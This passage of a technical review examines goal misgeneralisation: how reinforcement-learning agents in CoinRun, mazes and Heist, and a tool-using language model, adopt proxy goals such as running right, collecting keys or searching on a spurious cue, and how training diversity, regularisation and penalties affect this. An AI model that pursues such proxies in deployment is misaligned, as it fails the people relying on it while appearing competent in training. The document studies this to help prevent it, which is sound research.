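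Some methods go further than the bottleneck. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that learns to predict future states from earlier ones and minimises the information the policy takes in from its surroundings. In ordinary CoinRun the coin's location is entirely predictable, but a policy would need extra information to find a coin placed mid-level, and this method would penalise that. It would presumably reduce the penalty on the proxy even further, though nobody appears to have tested it with a moved coin.

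### Where regularisation helps

A weight penalty or a bottleneck works well against memorised routes, because each route adds to the penalty but brings reward in only one level. It works less well against running to the end, because that single rule adds little to the penalty and covers every training level.

Penalties can also help when the intended feature is the simpler one. This may explain why the bottleneck did well in the classification test that Igl and colleagues ran before turning to agents. The misleading pattern came in many versions and filled the whole observation of 100 numbers, while the intended pattern was 20 numbers long and appeared in one of three places. The intended pattern probably took less information to encode, so the result is consistent with the argument that a complexity penalty favours simpler features. It does not show that bottlenecks favour the intended feature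 in general.

Regularisation may also help when α is small but not zero, because a large network can follow the proxy in most cases and memorise the exceptions. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes this for a linear task that has a perfectly reliable feature, a shortcut and noise. Ordinary training tends towards the classifier with the largest margin, which is the one that maximises the score of its least certain training example for weights of a given size. The paper proves that this classifier can rely on the shortcut and the noise, even though using the reliable feature alone would produce no errors. The noise differs from example to example, so the classifier can use it to identify the few on which the shortcut fails.

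The paper's remedy is to require equal margins on all examples instead of large ones. In the linear example above, the margin is w_c + k × w_p when the signals agree and w_c − k × w_p when they disagree, so the two are equal only if w_p is 0. Consistent with this, linear models trained with a loss that discourages very large margins used the reliable feature and reached almost perfect test accuracy. At α = 0 the signals never disagree, so every combination of weights gives equal margins and the requirement no longer rules any of them out.

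*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) gives experimental evidence on both situations for image classifiers. The experiments added a shortcut to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied how closely it matched the correct class. The table gives results with λ at 0.1. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy without the shortcut.

| Correlation of shortcut and class | Clean accuracy | Reliance on the shortcut |
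|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 58.5% | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 10.2% | 1.0 |

With the penalty, the network reached 58.5 per cent accuracy when the shortcut had a correlation of 0.95. When no training picture contradicted the shortcut, the network with the same penalty did no better than guessing among ten classes.

At 0.95, the effect depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. With λ between 0.001 and 0.01, the weights kept growing throughout the 200 passes over the data and the network kept relying on the shortcut. With λ between 0.05 and 0.3, the weights grew, then shrank by up to 21.6 per cent, and clean accuracy was highest. With λ at 0.5 or above, the penalty kept the weights small from the start and suppressed learning.

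This differs from the linear example, in which a stronger penalty always increases the proxy's relative influence. A likely reason is that the linear model can't memorise, whereas a deep network can fit the contradicting pictures one by one with large weights. A moderate penalty increases the loss from memorising enough that using the real features gives a lower total loss. An intermediate λ might help a CoinRun agent in the same way if a few of its training levels had moved coins. However, the experiment varied λ only at a correlation of 0.95, so the result for a perfect shortcut comes from a single penalty strength.

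*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also found that weight penalties mattered a great deal. It compares methods that use masks to show an image classifier which parts of a picture are relevant. In one test, the accuracy of four of these methods depended on the weight penalty and not at all on how many training pictures had masks. The paper ranks the penalty and the weight given to the masks among the most critical settings on complex data. But one method with a strong mask term hardly responded to the penalty. Unlike these classifiers, a CoinRun agent trains without anything that marks the coin as the relevant part of the picture.

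### Experiments that come close

No published experiment seems to vary a weight penalty, dropout or an information bottleneck and then measure whether a reinforcement-learning agent goes to the coin or to the end of the level. Cobbe and colleagues varied the regularisers but left the coin in place, and Langosco and colleagues moved the coin without varying the regularisers. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which objects maze agents pursue after more than 100 different training histories, but used a single network design and training algorithm. The closest comparison of regularisers is by Igl and colleagues, who tested classifiers, which had no goals to pursue. It is therefore only an inference, from the argument about the complexity penalty and from experiments on images, that regularisation can't be relied on to make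 an agent follow the coin.

The missing experiment would need only a modest amount of computing time. Langosco and colleagues report about 30 hours on one graphics processor for each training run. Testing the three regularisers at five strengths each, with five random seeds per strength, would take 75 runs, or about 2,250 hours. Each agent would train on ordinary levels and then play levels with moved coins. If heading right incurs a smaller penalty than following the coin, coin-following should not increase with the strength of the regulariser. A clear increase would mean that following the coin incurs a smaller penalty than the argument above suggests. Repeating the runs with a small share of moved coins in training would test whether a stronger penalty raises the share needed for agents to learn to follow the coin, as in the linear example, or whether a moderate penalty lowers it, as the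 image experiment suggests. Every agent would need its own invisible-coin baseline, because regularisation may change how often the agent touches coins by accident.

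## Which of several equally predictive features a policy adopts

A penalty on complexity favours the simpler policy, but one cannot tell from a game's rules which policy is simpler for a network. Experiments can instead train an agent while several features predict the reward equally well, then separate the features and record which one the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or denser, meaning that the agent meets them more often. They compare this with evolution, which selects for the number of descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

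### Keys and chests

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues adapted the Procgen game Heist to study a proxy of the denser kind. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent earns reward only for opening chests.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can open at most three chests, so every key is worth fetching. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, half the keys are useless, and fetching them lowers the return by delaying the reward. The trained agent still detoured to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the picture, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying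 to reach them.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible and to visit chests occasionally, partly because keys are a less sparse target. This is plausible because once the critic's estimate rises whenever the agent picks up a key, the actions that led to the key get credit immediately, before any chest opens. But keys were also the scarce item in training, since an agent with a key could easily find a chest. A policy that prioritised keys for this reason would behave the same way, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

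*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* discusses another example with the same difficulty. An agent earned reward for collecting apples while five monsters chased it, and each shield it collected would destroy one monster. Training episodes were short and full of monsters. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Several rules fit the training episodes, such as "collect shields and apples", "collect shields while there are monsters, and apples" and "collect five shields, then apples". The agent's behaviour fits the first rule, which is the simplest but also gives the agent the most things to pursue.

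### A yellow gem or a red line

In both of those games, the proxy is something the agent does on the way to the reward, but Langosco and colleagues also tested a choice between two visual features of the rewarded object itself. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went to the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The 102 trials exclude mazes where the only path to the gem passed through the red line.

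Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether colour is simpler for a network than shape. They first noticed that the original test was uneven. The game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, and this made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore drew new objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which also cut the training time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor.

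Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes. A competent agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. When it was blue, some agents could no longer navigate competently.

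The way a computer stores colour explains this. A picture is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. The table shows what each grid contains when the background is black.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
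| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |

In training, an agent can detect the yellow line equally well through the red grid or the green one. If it relies on the green grid, it can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem, the only object it can see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that agents choose a colour channel arbitrarily and that this choice produces the apparent preference for colour. They suppose that the agents that went to the green line used the green grid. Those agents would have seen both a gem and a line and chosen the line, so they can't have been indifferent to shape.

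With textured backgrounds, the red line and the green line gave quite different results, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute to the backgrounds being uneven across the three colours. When they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, the difference largely disappeared. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The more an agent preferred the green line to the red one, the more it tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. But this relationship accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it probably did recognise the shape.

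A further 512 agents trained on a white line, which appears in all three grids. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. When two features predict reward equally well and are about equally easy to detect, the random seed may therefore determine which one an agent adopts. Testing one agent then gives little information about how another will behave, even if it was trained with the same code and settings.

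### Training on two goals in sequence

Brown and Young looked for regularities across many training histories, using a smaller maze game. Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid containing one goal object, which has a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step. Episodes last at most 200 steps. In training, the goal's colour and shape always appear together, so the agent could use either to find it.

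They trained one agent on each of the twelve possible goals for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. To test an agent, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which it reached first. Adding a new colour, green, and two new shapes gave 24 objects, or 276 pairs, and every agent played 100 mazes with each pair.

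Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between two objects. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. If an agent chooses between A and B, the predicted probability of A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means a probability of 64 per cent. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The predictions identified the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. This figure leaves out near-ties and is an average that also includes 190 agents trained with distracting objects, which are described below. Preferences this consistent can't come from erratic behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

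Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how much an agent values that feature. The averages for agents trained without distracting objects show several patterns:

- **Shape usually outweighed colour.** The cross had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest. There were exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds.
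- **Early goals persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it anything in the second stage.
- **A familiar feature hindered the learning of a new one.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.
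- **Order mattered when the two goals shared a feature.** Reversing the stages could then change the final preferences significantly. It made little difference when the goals had nothing in common.

An agent that already goes to red objects will reach the red cross without attending to its shape, so it has little left to learn. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light. This suggests that a CoinRun agent that already runs right may learn less about the coin in later training if running right still earns much of the reward.

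### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It imitates training, but replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden variables, w. A list φ describes an object by marking its colour and shape among ten possible features. The value of the object to the agent is

v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of numbers, the saliency matrix, that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far learning about one feature affects another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

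p = e^v / (1 + e^v),

and otherwise reaches nothing. Simulated training changes w step by step to increase

J = p + τ × h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The term p rewards reaching the goal. The entropy h(p) holds p below 1, and τ sets its strength. The slope of J with respect to w is

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ.

Two facts follow from this formula. The slope is zero when v reaches 1/τ, so training stops once the goal has that value. And w only ever moves in the direction Sᵀφ, so training on one goal does not directly reduce the value of features that the goal lacks, except where S links them. If w starts a stage at w₀ and the stage runs to completion, it ends at

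w = w₀ + (1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² × Sᵀφ.

The bracket is the shortfall between the value the goal needs and the value it already has.

A simple example with illustrative numbers reproduces most of the patterns. Suppose that all features are equally salient and independent, that their values start at zero, and that the values of a goal's features must add up to 2. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the agent has trained on a red diamond first, red already has a value of 1, so the red cross needs only 1 more. Red and cross each gain 0.5, ending at 1.5 and 0.5.

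| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the second stage, the diamond keeps its value, the shared colour gains value, and the new shape gains less than it would have alone. Reversing the order of the stages changes the result only if the goals share a feature.

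If the features differ in salience, the shortfall divides in proportion to the square of each feature's strength, as it did between the coin and the proxy in the linear example that had no distinguishing cases. Brown and Young estimated squared strengths of about 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Ignoring links between features, training on a red cross should therefore give the shape about two thirds of the value, while training on a red diamond should give the colour slightly more than half. This agrees with the two agents' preferences for crosses and red objects respectively.

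All agents share the same S, τ and starting value for w, which together make 57 numbers. Brown and Young fitted these to the agents' choices. The program can then predict an agent's preferences from only a description of that agent's training. They compared the model with simpler versions, measuring error as the distance between predicted and observed choices.

| Version of the model | Error on new training histories | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
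|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No links between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so earlier training matters. The order of the stages matters much less on average. In the first column, the full model and the version without order differ by less than the statistical error. The full model identified the preferred object in 79 to 88 per cent of clear-cut pairs, depending on how one treats episodes that reached neither object. These percentages come from the same data used to fit the model.

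The model describes behaviour and is not evidence that the network contains ten such variables. Researchers also have to estimate each feature's saliency from trained agents, so the model could not have predicted from the rules of CoinRun that agents would learn to move right rather than pursue the coin. It might predict how a second stage of training would change an agent whose preferences researchers had already measured.

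### Distracting objects in training

The other 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze during at least part of their training. This distractor had a fixed colour and shape and earned nothing. With a distractor present, the model has three outcomes, and the probability of reaching the goal becomes

p_g = e^(v_g) / (e^(v_g) + e^(v_d) + 1),

where v_g and v_d are the values of the goal and the distractor. Apart from a common factor, training now changes w in the direction

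(1 − p_g) × Sᵀφ_g − p_d × Sᵀφ_d,

where p_d is the probability of reaching the distractor. The subtracted term lowers the value of the distractor's features. If a feature belongs to both objects, the two terms partly cancel and leave only the probability of reaching neither.

Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red diamond, and the agent is initially equally likely to reach the cross, the diamond or nothing. If the features are equally salient and independent, the first update raises the weight on red by 1 unit and the weight on cross by 2, and lowers the weight on diamond by 1. Without the distractor, the weights on red and cross would rise equally. A distractor that shares the goal's colour therefore shifts learning towards the goal's shape, because colour no longer identifies the goal.

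When fitted only to agents without distractors, the model predicted the choices of agents with distractors about as well as it fitted the full data. Its error was 0.154, compared with 0.366 when assuming equal probabilities. This supports the model's account, although Brown and Young did not analyse separately how each distractor changed the agents' preferences. In CoinRun, the equivalent would be a level in which the coin is no longer at the end of the map.

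### Whether colour or shape comes first

Brown and Young's 2026 study found that shape usually outweighed colour, while the agent in Langosco and colleagues' earlier study chose colour in 89 per cent of trials. Brown and Young do not discuss the earlier result, so any reconciliation is an inference, but both findings could be right for several reasons.

The 89 per cent comes from a single training goal, while the preference for shape is an average over many. If the agent trained on a red diamond had been the only one, it would also have looked like evidence for colour. A thin diagonal line that often vanishes when the picture shrinks is probably hard for a network to learn, whereas the shapes in the newer study fill cells of 16 by 16 pixels in a larger picture. Yellow also occupies two colour grids, so an agent that used only one of them would have missed some objects of the right shape.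 Red, blue and green in the newer study each occupy one grid.

The networks also differed, with Langosco and colleagues using an IMPALA network and Brown and Young using the shallower Nature-CNN. The later study trained each agent with a single random seed. The results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek show that this is risky for conclusions about any one agent, but less so for averages over a hundred. Neither colour nor shape seems to be the simpler feature in general. The feature an agent adopts depends on how strongly its particular network responds to the particular colour or shape.

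### Correlations that the agent creates itself

In these mazes and in CoinRun, the designers of the training levels made the features coincide. An agent's own habits can also make features coincide, even if the levels do not, and researchers call this policy confounding. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives the example of an office robot that fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked and the robot has to go through the printer room to reach the coffee machine, it comes back with a photocopy, because during training it had entered that room only to make copies.

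His main example is a corridor with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6. A key lies at the left end and a door at the right end. The agent knows its position and whether it has the key. Opening the door with the key earns 1 point, reaching it without the key earns nothing, and each step subtracts 0.01. In training, the agent always starts at position 2, goes left for the key and then right to the door. A competent agent always has the key by the time it reaches position 6, so there it can ignore whether it has the key and rely on its position. An agent that does this goes straight to the door and earns nothing if it starts a test at position 6 without the key.

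This correlation strengthens as the policy improves. At position 6, an agent that moves at random has the key 83.2 per cent of the time, while one that takes the best action with probability 0.9 has it 99.9 per cent of the time. Cases that could teach the agent to check for the key therefore become rarer.

Suau argues that the advantage, which PPO already uses, weakens the effect. It can be written as Q − V, where Q is the return that follows an action in a given situation and V is the critic's estimate. If the critic ignores the key, V is an average over all situations and actions at that position, with and without the key. Let P be the share of one particular combination of situation and action in this average, and Q̃ the average return of all the others. Then

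V = P × Q + (1 − P) × Q̃,

and subtracting this from Q gives

advantage = (1 − P) × (Q − Q̃).

The factor 1 − P makes updates small for frequent combinations and large for rare ones. The table shows the effect at position 6 when the critic's only input is the position.

| Probability of the best action | Has the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
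|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In every row, the raw return is 1 with the key and 0 without it. An agent trained on raw returns therefore gets a full update towards moving right each time it arrives with the key, and no update when it arrives without it. If it is trained on advantages instead, the common arrivals with the key soon have almost no effect, and the rare arrivals without it produce strong updates against moving right.

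Training with advantages and training on raw returns would give the same average update over infinitely many samples. They differ because each update uses a limited batch, which may contain no example of an agent at position 6 without a key. In three small grid worlds, agents trained with advantages did well both in training and when forced off their usual paths, while agents trained on raw returns did badly off those paths. Larger batches helped the raw-return agents in two of the three worlds.

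Most PPO implementations, however, rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread before the update. A batch of tiny advantages then has as much influence as any other, and the factor 1 − P no longer has its intended effect. Suau found that PPO agents trained with this rescaling failed the key test, which may explain why earlier work had found PPO prone to such habits.

These grid worlds were designed to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex games. The formula gives more weight to rare situations, but a situation that never occurs still has zero weight. In ordinary CoinRun, no policy can come across a coin in mid-level, so advantages can't teach the agent to stop for one.

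### A cue that triggers a web search

Language models that use tools can pick up similar habits. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, to answer questions using web search and a tool that runs Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics questions, for which code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer. Training used group relative policy optimisation, which samples several answers to each question (here eight) and reinforces those that score better than the others.

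In each training run, Yang and colleagues added a single cue to all the factual questions: a made-up web-index label, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. They then gave the trained model mathematics questions with and without the cue. The table shows how often the model searched on two sets of these questions, DeepMath and the easier GSM8K.

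| Cue in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The cue increased how often models searched by up to 39.2 percentage points. Models trained without any cue searched at most 1.8 points more often when it was present, so the habit came from training. The model often ignored the search results and answered correctly anyway. When the cue was the web-index label, accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0 per cent with it and 84.4 per cent without it, so a test that checked only answers would hardly have revealed the problem. The answer-tag instruction reduced GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4 per cent without it to 81.6 per cent with it.

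When Yang and colleagues added programming cues, such as the header of a Python script, to the mathematics questions, they saw no comparable effect. The model ran code on factual questions no more than models trained without the cue. The researchers connect this with what the model had learned. A cue can become attached to a tool only if using the tool brings reward, and the model's accuracy on DeepMath stayed between about 45 and 50 per cent during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent.

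A further experiment swapped the cues between question types to test whether their meaning also mattered. Programming cues on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, although the model had learned to search well. Search-related cues on mathematics questions again had no clear effect. The cue and the question type coincided perfectly in every case, so the difference between search-related and programming cues on factual questions comes from their salience. The language model probably already associated some of these labels with searching.

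The habit also depended on how reliable the cue was. With the answer-tag instruction, Yang and colleagues varied the share of cued training questions that called for a search. At 80 per cent, the cue still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70 per cent it had no effect. They are unsure whether this threshold holds for other cues. The threshold is also hard to compare with a share of distinguishing levels, because an unnecessary search does not reduce the reward if the answer is still right.

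The tested remedy penalises such searches. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool, and each unnecessary call reduces the reward by 0.5 points, half the value of a correct answer. With this penalty, the search rate on cued mathematics questions fell to 0.3 per cent or less for all three cues. Accuracy on cued GSM8K questions rose to about 92 per cent.

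Unlike a distractor or a moved coin, the penalty changes the reward and not the training situations. In these runs, the cue still never accompanied a mathematics question during training, so the model may have learned either to search only when necessary or to search less in general. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only on mathematics questions, where the two would look the same. They also used one random seed per run, so the size of each effect could change on retraining.

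## How many training levels must separate the coin from the end of the level

Agents in CoinRun needed far fewer counterexamples to change their behaviour than the language model in the web-search experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin lay at a random spot. A share of just 2 per cent made the agents run past moved coins far less often, and larger shares reduced the problem further.

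These agents trained on 100,000 levels, so 2 per cent is 2,000 levels. If an agent spent equal time on every level, it played those 2,000 for about 4 million of its 200 million time steps. An agent that only ran right would probably have missed the reward in fewer than 2,000 levels, because it would have touched some moved coins by chance. Armstrong and colleagues' agent touched 59 per cent of moved coins without seeking them, and at that rate the agent would have missed the reward in about 0.8 per cent of the training levels.

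Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2 per cent, so their result does not show that 2 per cent is the minimum needed. That share also reduced the problem without eliminating it. Langosco and colleagues wrote only that the agents' behaviour "greatly improved", although Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described the result as preventing goal misgeneralisation.

Shah and colleagues also trained agents on more diverse CoinRun levels and report that this prevented goal misgeneralisation. They found a similar effect in their game with apples, shields and monsters when they lengthened the training episodes and left the levels unchanged. The agent that kept collecting shields had trained in 25-step episodes. Agents trained in 100-step episodes often destroyed every monster well before the end and learned to collect apples once the monsters were gone. In 200-step tests, they behaved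 almost identically to agents trained in 200-step episodes.

### Many small moves or a few large ones

How far the rewarded object moves matters as well as how often. In the maze game where an agent looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. They varied the region's size from 1 to 16, then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents did better the larger the region had been, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers were somewhat surprised that agents still headed for the corner when the cheese was often elsewhere.

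This result conflicts with the one from CoinRun if judged only by how often the cheese moves. If the region's size counts squares along each side, a region of size 5 has 25 squares, and the cheese is outside the corner in about 96 per cent of levels. Yet moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels was enough for a large improvement.

The conflict disappears once we consider how much reward a policy loses by following the proxy. Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner first and then fetches the cheese if it is close by. The mouse makes only a short detour when the cheese is a few squares from the corner, but never gets the cheese when it is at the other end of the maze.

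These agents trained with a discount of 0.999, so each step after the first multiplies the reward by 0.999. For example, if the cheese is worth 1 and the direct route takes 30 steps, that route earns 0.971, and a route with 8 extra steps earns 0.964.

| Training levels | Share with moved cheese | Loss in each such level | Average loss over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese often moves a few squares | 96% | 0.008 | 0.007 |
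| Cheese rarely moves, but far | 2% | 0.971 | 0.019 |

In this example, the rare large moves reduce the mouse's average reward by more than twice as much as the frequent small ones, although they occur in far fewer levels. Training therefore discourages the corner-first rule more strongly when the moves are rare but large.

Moving the cheese far from the corner also gives the agent practice at finding it in more of the places it may appear later. Small moves teach the agent that the cheese isn't always exactly in the corner, but they give it no practice at finding cheese farther away, and going to the corner and looking around still works in every training level.

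Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a 13-by-13 maze. They moved the cheese out of the corner in a fixed share of the training levels and varied how far away it could be. Standard training gave poor results on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, whatever distance they allowed in training, even when the moved cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The share of levels with moved cheese was therefore probably too small for distance to make a difference.

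### When a policy devoted to the proxy passes as nearly optimal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formal account of how rare distinguishing levels can be before a proxy may survive training. Let V(π, θ) be the average return of policy π in level θ, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that pursues the proxy perfectly has

V(π, θ) < (best possible return in θ) − C.

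The constant C is the threshold above which a shortfall in return counts as serious. If C is 0.5, a level is distinguishing when some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses more than half of the full range of returns.

A maze level counts as distinguishing if at least one policy that pursues the proxy perfectly does badly on the true reward. Suppose the proxy is reaching the corner and the cheese lies two squares away from it. One policy goes to the corner and stays there, losing the whole reward. Another goes to the corner and then takes the cheese, losing almost nothing. Both pursue the proxy perfectly, because the proxy does not depend on what happens after the mouse reaches the corner. The level is distinguishing because the first policy fails, but training in it does little to discourage the second. This is why the paper's full term is "possibly" distinguishing. A high share of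 distinguishing levels therefore does not guarantee that training penalises the version of the proxy that an agent has learned.

In training, a share α of the levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, when people use the agent, a larger share β is C-distinguishing. The most concerning case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so the last quantity, ε, is an assumed limit on how far the trained policy's average return on the training levels falls below the best possible average.

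Theorem 1 of the paper states that if α is at most ε, at least one policy

- comes within ε of the best average return in training,
- pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and
- earns more than β × C less than the best possible average return in deployment.

The proof constructs such a policy. The policy pursues the proxy perfectly in every level and loses more than C in each distinguishing level. In non-distinguishing levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly also means pursuing the intended goal perfectly, so the policy loses nothing. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so it can lose at most 1 in a distinguishing level. Since these levels make up a share α of training, its average training loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss exceeds β × C.

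Suppose that α = 0.02, ε = 0.05, β = 1 and C = 0.5, that the best possible return is 0.9 in every level, and that the policy loses just over 0.5 in each distinguishing level.

| | Best possible average return | Policy devoted to the proxy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Deployment | 0.9 | Just under 0.4 | Just over 0.5 |

A shortfall of 0.01 in training is well within the allowed 0.05, so the training score gives no reason to reject the policy. In deployment, the same policy loses more than half of the achievable return.

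Requiring α to be at most ε is stricter than this example needs, because it allows for a policy that loses everything in distinguishing levels. A policy that loses L on average in these levels passes whenever α × L is at most ε. If L is about 0.5 and ε is 0.05, the policy could pass with α as high as about 10 per cent.

### Possible does not mean likely

The theorem shows that a policy pursuing only the proxy can pass, but it does not show that training will find such a policy. A policy that pursues the coin also passes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model the inductive bias that would favour one over the other.

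In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues' agent with the deeper network completed about 98 per cent of levels when it trained on an unlimited supply. If every level can be completed, its training stopped about 0.02 short of the best possible score. By the estimate above, an agent that only ran right would lose about 0.008 on average. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different agents and versions of the game, but it suggests that running right would have counted as nearly optimal. Even so, most of this behaviour disappeared when the coin was separated from the end of the level in 2 per cent of training levels.

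A likely reason is that a small loss can still push training in a consistent direction. Deaths in CoinRun have many causes, such as a mistimed jump or an enemy that appears late, and no single change to the policy prevents them all. Missed coins have one cause, so the updates from levels with missed coins tend to change the policy in the same way. The theorem does not capture this difference because it treats all losses of the same size alike.

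A short calculation gives a partial converse. The average loss in training is at least α times the average loss on distinguishing levels. If training ends within ε of the best average, then

average loss on distinguishing levels ≤ ε / α.

This holds for any policy, but only for the kinds of distinguishing levels that appeared in training. The table shows the largest loss still possible on those levels.

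| ε | α = 1% | α = 2% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No limit | No limit | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | No limit | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

"No limit" means the policy could lose the whole reward in every distinguishing level. A developer can lower the maximum loss either by adding distinguishing levels or by training closer to the optimum. In a complex game, however, ε is hard to know because nobody knows the best possible average exactly. Checking the agent on a separate set of distinguishing levels is more direct.

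### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how many distinguishing levels agents need in practice. They built three games in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze, where each square has a 25 per cent chance of containing a wall. The agent sees the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids, called channels, with one for the walls, one for the mouse and others for the objects. An episode lasts at most 128 steps.

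| Game | What earns reward | Proxy | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

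The classification is approximate. For example, cheese placed at random may land in the corner or behind walls where the mouse can't reach it. In Cheese in the Corner, about 18 per cent of ordinary levels and 7 per cent of levels with randomly placed cheese are unsolvable. The agent learns nothing from an unsolvable level about which goal to pursue, so the effective share of distinguishing levels is slightly lower than the nominal share.

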